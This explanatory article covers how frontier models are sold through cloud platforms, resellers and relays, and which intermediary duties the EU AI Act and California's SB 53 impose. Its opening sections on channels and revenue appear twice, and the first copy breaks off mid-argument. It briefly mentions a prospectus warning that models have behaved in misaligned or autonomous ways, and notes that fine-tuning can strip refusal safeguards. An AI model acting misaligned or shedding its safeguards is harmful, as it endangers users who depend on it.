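# What cloud platforms and resellers owe when they distribute frontier AI models

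## How frontier models reach customers through cloud platforms and resellers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT series) and Google (Gemini). Business customers rarely have their own copy of a model. Their software sends text or images over the internet to a computer that runs the model and returns an answer, and the customer pays by the amount of text sent and received. The company that runs the model for each request is often not the one that trained it.

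The company that trains a model and controls its release is the developer. Any other firm that sells or supplies access to the model is an intermediary. Some intermediaries are cloud platforms, which rent out computing power and serve other companies' models on it: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Model Garden are the large ones. Others are resellers, which sell access that somebody else hosts, with the developer's permission or without it. ("Distributor" is not a synonym for any of these. Each law that uses the word gives it a meaning of its own.)

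Each extra firm in the chain adds distance between the people who know about a model and the people who depend on it. The developer has tested the model, the cloud platform handles traffic from many customers, and the buyer may have read only one product page. The developer or a firm in the middle may know of a danger that the buyer doesn't. What the firm in the middle then owes depends largely on what each firm can see and what it can switch off.

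### One request, five channels

An insurance company that wants Claude to summarise a claim file full of medical details can send the file by any of five routes.

| Channel | Who runs the model | Who can see the prompt | Who bills | Who holds the customer's contract | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
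| Cloud platform | Usually the platform | Platform; developer only where the terms allow it | Platform | Platform for the cloud account, often the developer for the model | Platform directly; developer through its agreement with the platform |
| Authorized reseller of cloud access | Cloud platform | Platform; reseller if it administers the account | Reseller | Reseller, with platform and developer terms attached | Reseller or platform; developer indirectly |
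| Routing service | Whichever host the router picks | Router and host | Router | Router, with the host's or developer's terms attached | Router for one customer; host for the router's whole account |
| Unauthorized relay | Developer or a host, if the model is genuine | Relay operator and host | Relay operator | Relay operator, if anyone | Relay operator; developer or host by closing the relay's accounts |

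When the insurer uses the developer's own service, the file goes to Anthropic, which checks the insurer's key, runs the model and keeps whatever records its terms allow. Anthropic rents data centers and chips from Amazon to run Claude, but Amazon doesn't sell the model to the insurer on this route.

On Bedrock, the insurer signs in with its existing Amazon account, and Amazon runs the model. The developer hands over its software, and Amazon copies it into accounts that Amazon controls. The developer's staff cannot enter those accounts or read what passes through them. Customers with confidential files like this design, but it also means that the developer, which understands the model best, can't watch how people use it unless the terms for a particular model make an exception. The company that bills the customer doesn't always run the model. When Claude came to Microsoft Foundry in November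 2025, Anthropic kept it on its own infrastructure, and Microsoft supplied the account and the bill.

In the newest arrangement of this kind, OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 that its models and its coding tool, Codex, were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, treated the deal as a way for OpenAI to expand its reach through a competitor. The three models on offer are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, and every query passes through an isolated gateway that ties into the customer's audit logs and identity controls, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) describes an invite-only test in which approved businesses may use the models for internal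 development and testing but not in production. General availability was to follow within weeks, according to OpenAI's announcement as relayed by Newsroom America's *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026).

JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade, disponibilizando modelos da OpenAI* (2026) reports Google's claim, as the seller, that prompts and outputs stay inside the customer's designated data perimeter and never train foundation models, with an option for zero retention. The customer has to choose zero retention, and a promise not to train on prompts does not rule out someone reading them.

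Google also tells customers that they need no separate contracts with each vendor, though those who buy through a marketplace may still have a contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, contracts directly with customers who buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard. A marketplace buyer may have accepted the developer's terms with a click, without negotiating them. Our insurer should check what each firm has promised it, because a single bill can cover two contracts.

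An authorized reseller adds another firm between Amazon and the customer, but Amazon still hosts the model. CloudKeeper (2026), a company that helps businesses cut their cloud bills, announced in February 2026 that it had applied and been authorized to resell Claude on Bedrock, and that it would combine procurement, billing and technical support. In April, RapidScale (2026), a managed-services firm, announced that it had been selected for what it called a pilot of Anthropic's reseller program on Amazon's cloud, after an application process that lasted months and admitted very few partners to the first group. Both accounts are the firms' own press releases, and they present selection as proof of technical skill. Neither mentions a duty to warn customers about model risks or to pass on safety notices, but press releases rarely would, so the omission is weak evidence about what the reseller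 agreements contain.

A routing service, such as the well-known OpenRouter, works differently. The insurer holds one key and one prepaid balance with the router, and either names a model or lets the router choose based on price and speed. The router then forwards the claim file under its own account to whichever host is available. One request might go to Anthropic and the next to a cloud platform with its own logging rules. If the insurer allows substitution, the second request might even go to another developer's model, which has different known faults. The host receives the requests from the router and may have little idea who the insurer is. Large platforms now sell some of the same convenience. Google, for example, advertises the ability to switch among more than 200 models according to performance, delay and cost.

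The last route is the unauthorized relay, which no developer offers. Its operator opens accounts, or buys or steals access keys, and resells the access, usually to people whom the developer would refuse or who want a lower price. Relays are partly a failure of customer screening. The operator can read and keep everything customers send, including any claim files. Customers have no good way to tell whether the answers come from Claude or a cheaper model, and they all lose service at once when the developer closes the relay's accounts.

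How much business relays carry is unknown. Anthropic has disclosed that customers it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue that Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives for the first nine months of 2026. But the category covers every kind of violation, probably including rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, so relay traffic may be a large or a small part of it.

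### The money

Cloud platforms have become a main way for frontier models to reach customers. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned public share offering. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) draws on the filing to describe how sales through these platforms work. The platform bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

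Most of that climb happened by 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists the share as 32% for 2024 and 47% for 2025, so it has been nearly flat since. Marketplace sales still grew with total revenue. They made up around $4.5 million of the $41 million in revenue in 2023, and around $7.8 billion of the $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The 48% covers only January to June and may have changed, since the filing is a preliminary prospectus and Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts. The figure also understates how many people reach Claude through another company, because when a software company buys from Anthropic directly and builds Claude into a product for its own customers, that counts as a direct sale.

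The platforms' fees are harder to determine. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in 2025 on $2.16 billion of sales, or about 16 cents on the dollar. The rate looks much higher in 2026. Alba and colleagues report that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent only $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025, so its channel fees in the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and a little over $2.8 billion. On $7.8 billion of marketplace sales, that is about 35 cents on the dollar.

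I would not read this as proof that the platforms doubled their cut.

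## How frontier models reach customers through cloud platforms and resellers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT series) and Google (Gemini). Business customers rarely have their own copy of a model. Their software sends text or images over the internet to a computer that runs the model for each request and returns an answer, and they pay by the amount of text sent and received. The company that runs the model is often not the one that trained it.

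The company that trains a model and controls its release is the developer. Any other firm that sells or supplies access to the model is an intermediary. Some intermediaries are cloud platforms, which rent out computing power and serve other companies' models on it: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Model Garden are the large ones. Others are resellers, which sell access that somebody else hosts, with the developer's permission or without it. ("Distributor" is not a synonym for any of these. Each law that uses the word gives it a meaning of its own.)

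Each extra firm in the chain further separates the people who know about a model from the people who depend on it. The developer has tested the model, the cloud platform handles traffic from many customers, and the buyer may have read one product page. If the developer or an intermediary knows of a danger and the buyer doesn't, what the intermediary owes depends largely on what each firm can see and what it can switch off.

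### One request, five channels

Suppose an insurance company wants Claude to summarise a claim file full of medical details. Its programmers can send the file by any of five routes.

| Channel | Who runs the model | Who can see the prompt | Who bills | Who holds the customer's contract | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
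| Cloud platform | Usually the platform | Platform; developer only where the terms allow it | Platform | Platform for the cloud account, often the developer for the model | Platform directly; developer through its agreement with the platform |
| Authorized reseller of cloud access | Cloud platform | Platform; reseller if it administers the account | Reseller | Reseller, with platform and developer terms attached | Reseller or platform; developer indirectly |
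| Routing service | Whichever host the router picks | Router and host | Router | Router, with the host's or developer's terms attached | Router for one customer; host for the router's whole account |
| Unauthorized relay | Developer or a host, if the model is genuine | Relay operator and host | Relay operator | Relay operator, if anyone | Relay operator; developer or host by closing the relay's accounts |

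When the insurer uses the developer's own service, the file goes to Anthropic, which checks the customer's key, runs the model and keeps whatever records its terms allow. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centers and chips to run Claude, but on this route Amazon supplies only the infrastructure and doesn't sell the model to the insurer.

On Bedrock, the insurer signs in with its existing Amazon account, and Amazon runs the model. The developer gives Amazon its software, and Amazon copies it into accounts that Amazon controls. Amazon designed the service so that the developer's staff cannot enter those accounts or read what passes through them. Customers with confidential files like this arrangement, but unless the terms for a particular model make an exception, the developer, which understands the model best, can't watch how people use it. Customers can't always tell from the invoice who runs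 the model. When Claude came to Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic kept it on its own infrastructure, and Microsoft supplied the account and the bill.

In the newest arrangement of this kind, OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 that its models and its coding tool, Codex, were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden. *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) treated the deal as an expansion of OpenAI's reach through a competitor. The models offered are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, and every query passes through an isolated gateway, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026). Access was initially by invitation only, and approved businesses could use the models for internal development and testing but not in production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join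 Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned general availability within weeks.

In JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade, disponibilizando modelos da OpenAI* (2026), Google says that prompts and outputs stay inside the customer's designated data perimeter and never train foundation models, with options for zero retention. This is the seller's own description. Zero retention applies only if the customer chooses it, and a promise not to train on prompts doesn't guarantee that nobody will read them.

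Google also tells customers that they need no separate contracts with each vendor, which is easy to misread as meaning that they have no contract with the developer. *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026) explains that Anthropic contracts directly with customers who buy Claude through a cloud marketplace. A marketplace buyer may have accepted the developer's terms with a click, without negotiating them. Because one bill can cover two contracts, the insurer would do well to check what each firm has promised it.

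Some customers buy access through an authorized reseller, while the cloud platform still hosts the model. CloudKeeper (2026), which helps businesses cut their cloud bills, announced in February 2026 that it had applied and been authorized to resell Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, and that it would combine procurement, billing and technical support. In April, RapidScale (2026), a managed-services firm, announced its selection for a pilot of Anthropic's reseller program on Amazon's cloud, after an application process that lasted months and admitted very few partners to the first group. So the program was small and selective in the first half of 2026. Both accounts are press releases from firms that were accepted, and both firms present their selection as proof of expertise. Neither release mentions a duty to warn customers about model risks or to pass on safety notices, but press releases seldom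 would, so the omission is weak evidence about what the reseller agreements contain.

A routing service such as OpenRouter works differently. The insurer holds one key and one prepaid balance with the router, and either names a model or lets the router choose on price and speed. The router then forwards the claim file under its own account to whichever host is available. One request might go to Anthropic and the next to a cloud platform, each with its own rules on logging. If the insurer allows substitution, the second request might go to another developer's model, with other known faults. The host receives the traffic from the router and may have little idea who the insurer is. Large platforms now sell some of the same convenience. Google, for example, advertises the ability to switch among more than 200 models according to performance, delay and cost.

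The last route is the unauthorized relay, which no developer offers. Its operator opens accounts, or buys or steals access keys, and resells the access, often to people whom the developer would refuse or who want a lower price. Relays are therefore partly a failure of customer screening. The operator can read and keep every claim file a buyer sends, and the buyer has no good way to tell whether the answers come from Claude or a cheaper model. When the developer closes the relay's accounts, every customer using them loses service at once.

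How much business relays carry is unknown. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue that Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives for the first nine months of 2026. But this share covers every kind of violation, probably including rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, so relay traffic may be a large or small part of it.

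### The money

Large cloud companies are becoming the main sales channel for frontier developers and typically take a percentage, according to Reuters reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud* (2026). On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in preparation for a public share offering. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), Bloomberg's report on the filing, explains that the platform bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

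Most of that climb happened early. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* lists the share as 32% for 2024 and 47% for 2025, and it has been nearly flat since. Total revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026, which puts marketplace sales at around $4.5 million for 2023 and $7.8 billion for the first half of 2026. The 48% covers only January to June and may have changed since. It comes from a preliminary prospectus, which Anthropic amended on 2 November to add third-quarter results, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The 48% also understates how many people reach Claude through another company, because cloud marketplaces don't record the sale when a software company buys from Anthropic directly and builds Claude into a product for its own customers.

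The platforms' fees are harder to determine. Reuters, in the story that Business Standard carried, calculated that Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million in 2025 on $2.16 billion of sales, or about 16%. The share looks much higher in 2026. Alba and colleagues report that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the earlier period, so fees in the later one must have been between $2.7 billion and a little over $2.8 billion. That is about 35% of the $7.8 billion in marketplace sales.

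This does not prove that the platforms doubled their cut, because Anthropic's channel partners include other firms and the 16 cents was an estimate. A higher rate, more partners, or both could explain the totals. Either way, selling through others now costs Anthropic more than running Claude for its customers, which cost $2.38 billion in the same six months, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

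Developers disagree about who is the seller when a cloud platform distributes their models. Anthropic says it is the "principal" in the deal because it sets the price and delivers the service, so it books the full price as revenue and the platform's cut as a marketing cost. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider when Microsoft's cloud sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI has also told investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions. These are accounting positions, and a court deciding who is liable for a harm would consider other questions. Still, a developer that has told investors it delivers the service would find it awkward to tell an injured customer that the platform delivers it.

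Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, while Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $114.5 billion from Google. Anthropic describes the cloud providers in its filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they can see its pricing and may favour their own models. A platform deciding whether to warn customers about Claude partly owns, supplies and competes with the company that makes it, and earns a fee for as long as those customers keep buying.

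### Who knows about the risk

A known, undisclosed risk is a hazard that the developer or an intermediary knows about but nobody has disclosed to the customer. What anyone could fairly expect of the intermediary depends on who knows about the hazard.

Sometimes only the developer knows about a flaw in a model. Suppose its testers find that the model, given a claim file with two conflicting policy documents, invents a clause that reconciles them, and the developer keeps the finding in an internal report. The platform lists the model in good faith. It can't warn customers about a flaw it doesn't know about, so any dispute about its duty is over whether it should have asked the developer or run its own tests.

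The developer and the platform may also both know about the finding. The developer puts it in its system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, safeguards and known limitations, and the platform reads the card but leaves the finding off its product page. Customers may then not know about the finding, even though the platform can answer that the card is public. Mint, for example, counts 88 risk factors across 93 pages of Anthropic's public prospectus, and in the first of them Anthropic warns that its models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A programmer who switches on Claude in a cloud console has no reason to open a share prospectus, and if she did, the warning would be too general to help her decide what to do about claim files.

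In the remaining case, only the intermediary knows, and the way it hosts the model can make this likely. The developer may not know which host a router picked. If a gateway in front of OpenAI's models on Google Cloud stopped working properly, Google would probably find out first. And where a developer cannot read the prompts, the platform may be the only firm able to notice that customers have bypassed the safeguards. Because the developer can't warn anyone in this case, the buyer depends entirely on the intermediary.

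With an authorized reseller there are two intermediaries, and the same questions arise for each. Amazon, for example, might know something about a model on Bedrock that CloudKeeper does not. It is also hard to say what counts as a firm knowing something. One engineer's note about a fault differs from a management decision to stay quiet, and the law sometimes holds a firm responsible for what it should have found out.

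### Three kinds of duty

Someone who argues that a platform "should" warn its customers may mean that the law requires it, that a contract requires it, or that something ought to require it.

Legal duties come from statutes, regulations or court decisions, and they bind a firm whether or not it agreed to them. Regulators enforce some of these duties. Injured people can sue over breaches of others, sometimes without a contract with anyone in the chain. If Claude's summary omits a diagnosis and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay, the patient is in that position because she never bought access to a model from anyone.

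Contractual duties come from promises, so the parties can narrow them, cap the damages or exclude them altogether, and as a rule only the parties can enforce them. A sale through a cloud platform can involve at least three agreements: one between the customer and the platform, one between the customer and the developer, and one between the developer and the platform. The developer would use the last of these to require the platform to forward safety notices or suspend dangerous customers, and the customer normally never sees it. If the platform fails to forward a notice, the developer can enforce that agreement, but the customer that needed the notice usually cannot.

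Another category is duties that scholars, critics and legislators argue should exist. It includes bills that have not become law, however detailed, and most voluntary pledges by companies. But a contract can make a pledge binding by referring to it, and a regulator may treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

The invented clause in the claim file could fall under any of these headings, or none. A contract is most likely to cover it if the developer found the fault, because a developer drafting an agreement with a platform will think first of the notices it may need to send. The developer will give less attention to faults that only the platform can see, so buyers have more need of a law that covers those.

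## What AI regulation asks of an intermediary

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the European market. Amazon, Google and a small American reseller with one customer in Lyon therefore all have to work out whether they have duties under it. A cloud platform that lists another company's model and changes nothing seems to have almost no duties. It has more if it sells a finished product built on the model or retrains the model on a very large scale. In the United States, California's and New York's laws on frontier models apply to the companies that train the models, not to those that only host or resell them.

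### Models, systems and roles

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. An AI system is a working product that takes in information and produces text, predictions or decisions. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that courts use to interpret it, but they don't create duties.) For example, a claims assistant with a login page and a "summarise" button is a system, and Claude is the model inside it.

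A firm's duties depend on its role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the definitions, which the table below paraphrases.

| Role | Who has it | Covers | Does a firm that only lists another company's model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | A firm that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark | Systems and models | Probably not |
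| Importer | An EU firm that first brings to market a system carrying a non-EU firm's name | Systems | No |
| Distributor | Any other firm in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU | Systems | No |
| Deployer | A firm that uses a system under its own authority | Systems | Only for its own use |
| Downstream provider | The provider of a system with a model built into it, whoever made the model | Systems | Only if it builds a product around the model |

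The term "provider" needs the most care because nearly all the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers. Amazon did not develop Claude or commission it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) include two examples that bear on Amazon's position. If one company develops a model and uploads it to an online repository hosted by another, the developer is the provider. The guidelines also list a cloud computing service among the ways a model can first reach the market. Together, these examples suggest that Anthropic is the provider when it launches a model in Europe through Bedrock.

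The repository comparison isn't perfect, because a repository stores files for people to download, whereas Amazon runs the model, bills the customer and controls the account. The Commission's examples of providers don't include a firm in that position. Still, it would be hard to apply "develops, or has developed" to a company that did neither.

The customer is the deployer, even though the platform's computers do the work, because the customer decides what to send and what to do with the answer, so the use is under the customer's authority. Amazon is a deployer when its own staff use Claude for Amazon's business. The insurer from the previous section is the deployer of its claims assistant. If the insurer's own programmers built the assistant, the insurer is probably the provider as well, because a firm can put a system into service for its own use.

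### The gap around bare models

A cloud platform that sells Claude isn't a "distributor" under the Act, though it is one in ordinary English, because the definition covers only firms that make an AI *system* available. The omission of models doesn't look accidental, since the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" all mention both systems and general-purpose models, while those of "importer" and "distributor" mention only systems. The Act defines its umbrella term, "operator", as a list of roles, so a firm that only hosts a bare model isn't an operator either.

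The Act's history helps explain this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as a separate framework. The older part follows EU product-safety law, which has long given importers and shops their own duties, while the newer part deals with the company that made the model.

A customer's lawyer might reply that Bedrock does sell a system, since it comes with a console, a window for testing prompts and optional filters. That argument is reasonable, but accepting it would change little. A platform that built the console and put its own name on it would look more like the provider of a system than a distributor. A distributor's duties under the Act also apply only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose console normally isn't one.

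OpenAI now offers GPT-6 Astra and Codex on Google Cloud. Astra is a model, while Codex is a coding tool that people use directly, so it is much closer to a system. Google may therefore be a distributor of Codex but have no regulatory role for Astra, even though the same customer can get both through the same account.

Under the Act, a firm that hosts a bare model doesn't have to check that the developer has complied before listing it, stop selling it if there is reason to think it breaks the rules, or tell the developer about a fault it discovers. The developer of a very powerful model must keep assessing its risks and report serious incidents, but nothing in the Act obliges a host such as Amazon to pass on evidence that the developer can't see. The documentation that developers owe under Article 53 is for regulators and firms that build AI systems, so it may not reach the platform.

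There are some reasons to leave hosts out. A distributor of ordinary products mostly checks labels and paperwork, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent label. Making every platform repeat the developer's safety tests would be expensive and might add little. These reasons count much less against a duty to report what the platform has already found than against a duty to test. Reporting would cost little and may be the only way the developer learns of those findings.

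Article 25(4) may close part of the gap later. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and a firm that supplies components or services used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A platform that supplies the model for such a system plausibly falls under this rule. But the rule helps only customers who build high-risk systems, and it leaves much of the detail to negotiation.

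### What a distributor of a high-risk system must do

As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or a safety component of one. It may also be meant for use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. Annex III includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A tool that sets health premiums is therefore high-risk, though one that only summarises claim files probably is not.

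If a software company builds an insurance-pricing tool on Claude and sells it through a cloud marketplace, the marketplace becomes a distributor of a high-risk system. *Article 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the distributor's duties in full.

Before the tool goes on sale, the marketplace must check that it has a CE marking (the maker's sign that a product meets EU requirements), a declaration of conformity and instructions for use. It must also confirm that the provider and any importer have met certain duties, such as putting their names on the product. These are checks on paperwork, and the marketplace doesn't have to test how well the tool sets premiums.

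If the marketplace believes, or has reason to believe, that the tool breaks the requirements, it must not sell the tool until someone has fixed it. If the tool also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the marketplace must tell the provider or importer. If the problem comes to light after the sale, the marketplace must correct, withdraw or recall the tool, or make sure that another responsible firm does. If a tool it has already sold poses the same kind of danger, the marketplace must immediately inform the authorities as well as the provider or importer.

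Distributors must also ensure that storage and transport conditions do not compromise a system's compliance. That rule suits physical products such as medical scanners better than software, though it might cover a hosting fault that disables a required safeguard. Distributors must hand over their records and cooperate if the authorities ask.

The phrase "on the basis of the information in its possession" limits what the marketplace must know. It doesn't have to look for faults, but it can't ignore information it already has. If twenty insurers have complained to its support desk that the tool overcharges diabetics, the marketplace has reason to think something is wrong, even if no manager has read the complaints. This partly settles when a firm "knows" about a risk, at least for distributors.

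The list of people the distributor must inform does not include customers. A withdrawal only stops further sales, so the marketplace could report a problem to the software company and the authorities and take the tool off sale without telling existing buyers. A recall would reach them, because it means returning the tool or switching it off.

None of these duties applies yet. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 24 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under product-safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current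 wording, with additions in green and deletions in red.

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the National Law Review, the ban starts on 2 December 2026, a year before Article 24 applies. It covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider that keeps control of its system through a platform or web interface may have to monitor and report misuse.

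The recital that explains the ban discusses providers and deployers but not distributors. Since "placing on the market" means the *first* supply in the EU, a marketplace that later lists another firm's image generator may fall outside the ban. It could still be prosecuted under criminal law, which the Omnibus leaves in place. A platform that builds its own image generator from someone else's model is the provider of that system, so it cannot rely on this reading.

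### When an intermediary becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other firm can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways, and it then takes on the provider's much heavier duties. Article 25 applies on the same delayed timetable as Article 24.

A firm can become the provider of a high-risk system already on the market by putting its own name or trademark on it. If a marketplace renames a premium-setting tool "CloudPremium", the marketplace becomes the provider, although the two firms may divide the work differently by contract. A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The original provider must not have planned for the change in its conformity assessment, and the change must either affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A firm can also become the provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose,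 even if it doesn't change the code. For example, a reseller might take a claims assistant and sell it for setting health premiums.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A sensible developer or software company will probably put that exclusion in its terms.

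Neither Article 25 nor the rest of the Act specifies when someone who alters a bare model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

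That is a very high bar. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, leaves *N* about the same. So the ratio that matters is approximately

*D* (new data) ÷ *D* (original data) > 1/3.

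If the developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a reseller would have to train it on another 10 trillion to cross the threshold.

Resellers often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers don't have to tell them. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the class that includes the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The first threshold may be far below a third of the compute a developer used to train a frontier model, in which case a reseller that can't get the number faces a stricter test than one that can.

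Most of what cloud platforms let customers do falls far below either figure. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks the options from light to heavy. At the light end, a customer writes better prompts, adjusts a setting such as randomness, or gives the model company documents to consult, none of which involves further training. Fine-tuning comes next, and at the heavy end is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

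A compute threshold of this kind measures the size of a change but is a poor measure of its danger. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the original. Hacker and Holweg therefore want to combine the compute test with a review of whether the modification creates new risks or makes existing ones worse. Their test would cover a reseller that removes safeguards, but it would be harder to apply, since a small firm can count its computing hours more easily than it can predict everything its modified model might do.

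The European Commission's guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and the underlying question is still whether the change was significant, which leaves the Commission some discretion. Its *General FAQ* says more flatly that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass one third. A reseller that sells a version of a model with the safeguards removed would be unwise to rely on the FAQ alone.

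It may also be unclear who modified the model. On a cloud platform, the customer often supplies the examples while the platform runs the training and stores the result. The Commission suggests that control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor. That could make the platform the modifier, even if it never looked at the customer's data. For now, few fine-tuning jobs are large enough for the answer to matter.

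A firm that modifies a model enough to count as its provider has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version counts as one too, and the firm must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

An intermediary can also become a provider without modifying the model. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, but a firm builds the model into a system and sells that system in Europe anyway, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. The guidelines don't cover an unauthorized relay that sells Europeans access to the bare model. The reasoning behind the rule seems to apply to the relay, but the wording fits it poorly because the relay neither developed the model nor built a system.

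The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That power does not cover a platform that is not a provider, and no public case appears to have tested such a platform's position.

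### State laws on frontier models

The American state laws are easier to apply to an intermediary because they assign duties based on who trained the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

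CloudKeeper doesn't become a frontier developer by reselling Claude on Bedrock, however much it sells. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change that, because California counts the computing power that the firm itself used. The European threshold for fine-tuning is a third of the operations used to train the original model, while California's is fixed at 10²⁶, so the two are equal for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

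Amazon, Google and Microsoft are harder cases because they also train their own models. Google is almost certainly a frontier developer because of Gemini. Whether Amazon and Microsoft are too depends on training figures that companies seldom publish. If a platform qualifies, does it have duties for the other companies' models it sells?

California's SB 53 mostly doesn't regulate companies that only distribute another developer's model. Its requirements to have a risk framework and report incidents cover a developer's own frontier models. If Google noticed a critical incident involving Claude on its cloud, SB 53 would not require Google to report it, though Google could use the channel that the state must provide for reports from the public. Anthropic would have to report the incident once it discovered it, but that discovery might depend on Google telling Anthropic.

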